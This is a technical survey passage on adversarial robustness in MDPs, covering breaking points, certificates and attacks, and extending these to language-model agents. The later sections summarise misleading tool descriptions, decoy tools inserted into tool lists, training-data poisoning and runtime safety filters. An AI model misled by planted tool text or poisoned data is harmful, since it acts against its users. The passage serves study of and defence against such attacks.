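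| Adds 0.10 at one risky step | 0.80 | 0.8256 | 0.20; 0.231 |
| Falsifies the position reading | 0.90 | 0.90 | Never; never |
| Overrides each risky step with probability 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.897 | 0.22; 0.37 |
| Overrides at most one step, at a time of its choice | 0 | 0.864 | 1; 2 overrides |
| Overrides steps up to an average number per episode | | | 0.222; 0.462 |

The short route does better only when the adversary can raise the probability of a fall at every risky step. The long route has two such steps, but an adversary limited to one disturbance can raise the probability at only one of them. Overrides favour the long route because at B1 and B2 they send the robot to the ledge instead of making it fall. False readings do little harm because both of the robot's options are good.

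A designer who chose the rectangular model because it is easy to solve would therefore send the robot along the short route, even if the real threat were a single gust per crossing.

### From robust values to breaking points

Let $W(k)$ be a policy's lowest success probability against an adversary with at most $k$ disturbances per episode. Grover and colleagues prove that the worst-case breaking point is at most $k$ exactly when $W(k)$ no longer meets the requirement. On the long route under overrides, $W(k)$ first fails the requirement at $k=2$, so the breaking point is 2. A breaking point therefore shows only where $W$ crosses one threshold, and recovering the whole curve would require the breaking points for all thresholds.

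The curve doesn't determine the expected breaking point, but it does give bounds. Suppose the adversary uses $b$ disturbances per episode on average. At most a fraction $b/(k+1)$ of episodes can then contain more than $k$ disturbances. In the other episodes a limit of $k$ would have changed nothing, so the success probability is at least

$$W(k)-\frac{b}{k+1}.$$

For the long route and $k=1$, this is $0.864-b/2$, which stays above 0.7 until $b$ reaches 0.328. An adversary that uses up to two overrides in 24% of episodes and none in the rest breaks the requirement with an average of at most 0.481 overrides per episode. The true value, 0.462, lies between this upper bound and the lower bound of 0.328. It is below 0.481 because some robots fall at B1 before the adversary has used any overrides.

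If a policy's robust value under a per-step bound meets the requirement, no number of disturbances within that bound can break the policy, because the value is computed with the adversary disturbing every step. Both routes stay above 0.7 when every risky step has an extra 0.10 probability of a fall, so they have no breaking point for disturbances of that size, although one or two overrides break them.

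### Certificates from below, attacks from above

If a certificate shows that the requirement holds against $k$ disturbances, the breaking point is at least $k+1$. If an attack violates the requirement with $m$ disturbances, the breaking point is at most $m$. When $m = k+1$, the breaking point is exactly $k+1$, and finding it doesn't require solving the model.

The attack has to break the specification, and one failed episode doesn't do that if the specification allows failures. If a policy under attack succeeds in 65 of 100 episodes, its true success probability could still be about 0.73, so 100 episodes aren't enough to establish a violation of the 0.7 requirement, though the same rate over 1,000 episodes would be.

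The certificate and the attack must also use the same units. Policy smoothing limits the square root of the summed squared sizes of the disturbances. Converting this budget into a number of disturbances requires a cap on the size of each one, because a single uncapped disturbance could exceed the whole budget. If none is larger than $c$, then $k$ of them use at most $c\sqrt{k}$. A smoothed policy that succeeds with probability 0.95 keeps its guarantee above 0.7 up to a budget of about $1.12\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. With $c=0.4\sigma$, the guarantee covers seven disturbances, so the breaking point is at least eight.

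### What can be added to the state

Budgeted robust MDPs and worst-case breaking points can both be solved by adding the remaining budget to the state. An override is what Mannor and colleagues call a deviation, and the listed disturbances are its alternatives. Running their method for budgets of 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the breaking point for an episode of fixed length, and computing a breaking point produces the robust value for each budget along the way.

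In both cases, an agent that follows the best policy has to notice each disturbance. Sometimes the agent can't see what the adversary has chosen, for example when nature picks one environment from a finite list before the episode and keeps it. Suilen and colleagues describe how to turn this problem into a partially observable MDP by making the chosen environment a hidden part of the state. To get the worst case, one must also find the probabilities over environments that are worst for the agent. The translation allows the use of general methods for partially observable MDPs, but these MDPs are a harder class of problems. According to their survey, deciding whether an agent can reach a goal with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete for a list of environments and EXPTIME-complete for partially observable MDPs in general. For objectives without a time limit, computing the best policy in a partially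 observable MDP is undecidable, so no algorithm solves every instance.

### Why false readings resist the translation

For a fixed policy, false observations amount to a rectangular robust MDP. In each state, every observation the adversary may show leads to a distribution over next states, and these distributions form the uncertainty set for that state.

The translation fails when the policy has not been chosen yet, because the uncertainty set depends on the policy. In the three-state example of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary can change nothing against a policy that always stays, but it can force either action in every state against the policy that is optimal without an attack. A robust MDP needs one set, fixed before the designer chooses a policy. The only safe choice is the union of the sets for all policies, which lets the adversary force any action in any state and gives every policy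 a value of 0. Against the original adversary, however, a policy that stays with probability 0.9 guarantees 60.7 from S1.

One can still carry over a bound from attacks on actions. Suppose false readings change the policy's action probabilities by at most $\kappa$ in total variation distance. One can then draw the attacked and the unattacked action together so that they agree with probability at least $1-\kappa$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the argument used earlier for an attacker with partial control then limits the loss to

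$$\frac{\kappa}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\kappa\gamma)}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\kappa=0.001$ this is 9.1, less than half the 19.8 from Zhang and colleagues' own bound. It is still a worst case over tasks, and it doesn't help with a deterministic policy whose action can change, because $\kappa$ is then 1.

### Whether tolerance carries over

A policy that withstands one kind of disturbance may do badly under another. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested whether robustness to one kind carries over to others in teams of agents that learn to cooperate. They trained teams without disturbances on 18 tasks from four environments (robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic control and voltage control in a power grid), using three algorithms and 34 configurations of the training settings. They tested each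 team under 13 kinds of disturbance, six on observations, six on actions and one on physical parameters such as mass. With five training runs each and separate tests of how well teams recover after a disturbance, the study included 82,620 experiments.

Performance under one kind of disturbance correlated less with performance under another when the two affected different places (observations, actions or the environment) than when they affected the same place (F(2,153) = 9.53, p < 0.001). Correlations were also lower between disturbances that hit one agent hard and those that hit all agents mildly (F(1,142) = 4.36, p < 0.05).

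Li and colleagues conclude that these kinds of robustness are uncorrelated, but their test shows only that some correlations are lower than others. They probably also overstate the statistical significance. Thirteen kinds of disturbance form 78 pairs, but the first test's degrees of freedom imply 156 data points. The test therefore seems to include every pair twice. With 78 points, the statistic would be about 4.7 and p about 0.01. If the second test also includes every pair twice, correcting it would make its result non-significant.

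MADDPG did better under disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO did better under disturbed observations. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the noise it adds to its own actions throughout training. They also found that teams that performed better without disturbance tended to be more robust, but that this link weakened as the attacks became more damaging. This would be expected from robust-value curves, since each starts at the undisturbed value and they can cross only as the disturbance grows.

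Li and colleagues trained the teams in these comparisons without disturbances, so the results concern selecting a policy. (They also trained teams with a robust method, ERNIE, but only to test whether their tuning of the training settings helps there too.) In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on some disturbances helps with others, using language models that call tools, meaning external programs such as a search function. They trained a small model on requests with typos, tool lists with confusing duplicates and misleading tool descriptions, but never on runtime errors such as timeouts. Runtime errors lowered accuracy by 31.5 percentage points when the model was trained on clean data and by 23.1 points when it was trained with disturbances, a drop about 27% smaller.

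The other model seems to have become more persistent than the one trained on clean data, which may explain this. Under runtime errors, the model trained on clean data gave up without a second tool call in 47% of its failures, compared with 34% for the other model. Although the other model's training also included duplicate tools, it did not reduce the drop they caused, which was 14.3 points before and 14.7 after.

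In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues left misleading descriptions out of the training data. Accuracy on tasks with such descriptions rose from 18.8% to 23.0%, compared with 30.3% when an equally large training set included them. Roughly a third of the benefit carried over, which is useful but doesn't replace testing the disturbances one expects.

### Choosing the size of the disturbance

Sometimes the disturbance size comes from measurements, such as a sensor's rated error or records of past gusts. In training it is often a free parameter. The reward-preserving attacks of Schott and colleagues replace it with $\alpha$, the fraction of the gap between nominal and worst-case return that must stay achievable.

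They show what $\alpha$ means for the policy. Suppose one option is worse than another nominally but better in the worst case. The designer should switch to it if the gain in the worst case exceeds the nominal loss multiplied by

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

provided that the attacks use nearly all the harm they are allowed. At $\alpha=0.5$ both count equally. With 0.10 added at every risky step, the short route gains 0.0604 in the worst case and loses 0.0216 nominally. The rule therefore selects the short route for $\alpha$ below about 0.74 and the long route above that. This makes $\alpha$ easier to discuss with a client than a radius in sensor units, since it expresses how much ordinary performance one would give up for safety.

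The underlying attack radius still matters. If it is so large that the worst-case return is equally bad everywhere, no policy can improve the worst case, and the rule returns the policy that is optimal without any attack. In an ordinary robust MDP, a large radius can instead make the policy far too cautious. Schott and colleagues also warn that one can't simply blend the nominal and worst-case values, because in general no MDP has the blended values.

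Reward-preserving limits are sensible for training because an agent learns nothing from a hopeless task. They are less suitable for a guarantee because an intruder won't hold back on the narrow bridge to keep the crossing feasible. It is better to report the robust value over a range of disturbance sizes and mark which of those sizes the measurements support.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent receives a task in plain language and carries it out through tool calls. Its observation is the whole transcript so far, and changes to text have no natural measure of size. For example, deleting the word "not" is a smaller edit than rephrasing a paragraph but may do far more harm.

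*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by describing disturbances by kind. It alters the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions, and each change leaves something out, adds something irrelevant or introduces an error. A language model writes each alteration, and a second model checks that the task can still be solved. This check serves much the same purpose as a reward-preserving limit, though it is a yes-or-no judgement.

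They tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, which consists of professional work such as investment banking, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, which involves many software tools. GPT-5.6-Sol lost 5.7% of its score on the first and 12.6% on the second, while Claude Opus 5 lost 15.8% and 11.6%. Kimi-K3 was the most robust model on APEX-Agents, losing 2.5%, but it lost 28.1% on Toolathlon. Some of the change in ranking between benchmarks may be noise, because a clean score of 16 on Toolathlon corresponds to only four solved tasks. They also closely examined 30 of one model's failures and found that the agent rarely questioned the altered information.

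These scores average over the alterations, so they overstate the robust value. Counting a task as solved only if the agent solves every altered version of it would come closer to a worst case.

The results also depend on how disturbances are classified. Zhou and colleagues report that disturbed observations lowered the performance of the 21 models they tested by less than 5 percentage points, while what they call reward disturbances lowered it by about 40. Their observation disturbances are typos and paraphrases, and their reward disturbances are misleading tool names and descriptions, which the agent reads like any other text. In the terms used here, the reward disturbances are also false observations, and the most harmful kind in the study.

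*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) bounds the probability that an agent selects a suitable tool when someone inserts others into the list. The bound assumes that the inserted tools are drawn from a stated distribution, which a language model generates, so it does not cover an attacker who writes better decoys than that model.

#### Exact checking of small tasks

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) apply state-by-state model checking to language models, as Gross and colleagues had done for smaller networks. They describe each state of a small MDP in a prompt, translate the model's answer into an action, and compute the exact probability of an event such as falling through a hole in the ice.

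Their method has no adversary, but it could include one. Asking the model about every permitted alteration of the prompt would give the set of actions that false readings can trigger, and adding disturbances to the finished model would give breaking points. The main obstacle is that the method requires a known finite MDP, prompts that contain only the current state, and fixed random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. But deployed agents usually work from the transcript, and many sample their answers.

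#### Disturbances of the model itself

Operators compress language models to save money, so the model in use may differ from the one its developers trained. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, found that removing 20% of the channels in certain layers nearly destroyed an agent's performance in a simulated web shop. They call a policy uniformly robust if every permitted change leaves its return at most $\epsilon$ below the average over such changes. This definition ignores the unchanged policy's return, so an agent that fails completely after every change counts as perfectly robust. Researchers who use it should also report the drop from the original return.

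The adversary can also act before deployment by planting examples in the training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives a certificate against this that is in effect a lower bound on a breaking point. The method splits 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and combines the models trained on them, so each planted example can influence only one part. For the median test case, changing the selected tool takes at least 249 planted examples. The certificate covers single tool calls, not the outcome of a whole task. The agent selected the right tool in 67% of cases.

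#### A filter that works for any model

The closest relative of a robust MDP is a filter between the agent and its tools. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, reduce the transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory. These facts form the state. For each state, the filter lists the permitted types of tool call, always including one that stops the task and hands it to a person. Logs of earlier runs provide estimated transition probabilities and an $L_1$ set $\mathcal C_{s,a}$ around each estimate. The highest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps then satisfies

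$$V_k(s)=\max_{a\ \text{permitted}}\ \max_{q\in\mathcal C_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}q(s')\,V_{k-1}(s').$$

In an ordinary robust MDP the agent works against nature. Here both maximise the risk, so the bound covers every agent that stays within the filter, and operators can replace the language model without computing a new certificate. The bound therefore also covers an agent misled by false text in its transcript, as long as that text can't falsify the facts the filter relies on.

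Baheri and Wei state the assumptions openly:

- Given the facts and the tool call, the rest of the transcript must not affect what happens next.
- Unsafe states are permanent, and stopping is always possible and safe.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever agent makes the call.
- The designer knows every possible outcome of each call, though not the probabilities.

A file system can come close to meeting these conditions if the chosen facts are detailed enough. People who answer emails don't meet them, because they remember earlier messages and react to the sender. If the history shifts the transition probabilities by at most $\eta$ in $L_1$ distance, the bound rises by at most $T\eta/2$ over $T$ steps. With 20 steps and $\eta=0.01$, the increase can reach 0.1, which is a higher probability of a deleted database than most operators would accept. An attacker who controls a tool's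 responses can also produce outcomes at rates that never appeared in the logs, and the certificate then holds only if those rates lie within the estimated sets.

In a simulated file system, the filter remained safe even though a hazard was missing from the logs, whereas a method that ignored possible errors in the estimated probabilities certified safety but failed. Tests with seven agents, six of them based on openly available language models, produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. That result alone is compatible with an unsafe rate of up to about 0.3%.

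The main practical difficulty may be the amount of data needed. Suppose there are 50 combinations of state and call, and the designer wants 95% confidence overall. For a call with two possible outcomes and no logged accidents, the $L_1$ set bounds the risk below 1% only after about 38,000 logged uses. An exact binomial bound would need about 690, so a different set could greatly reduce the data needed to certify that accidents are rare.
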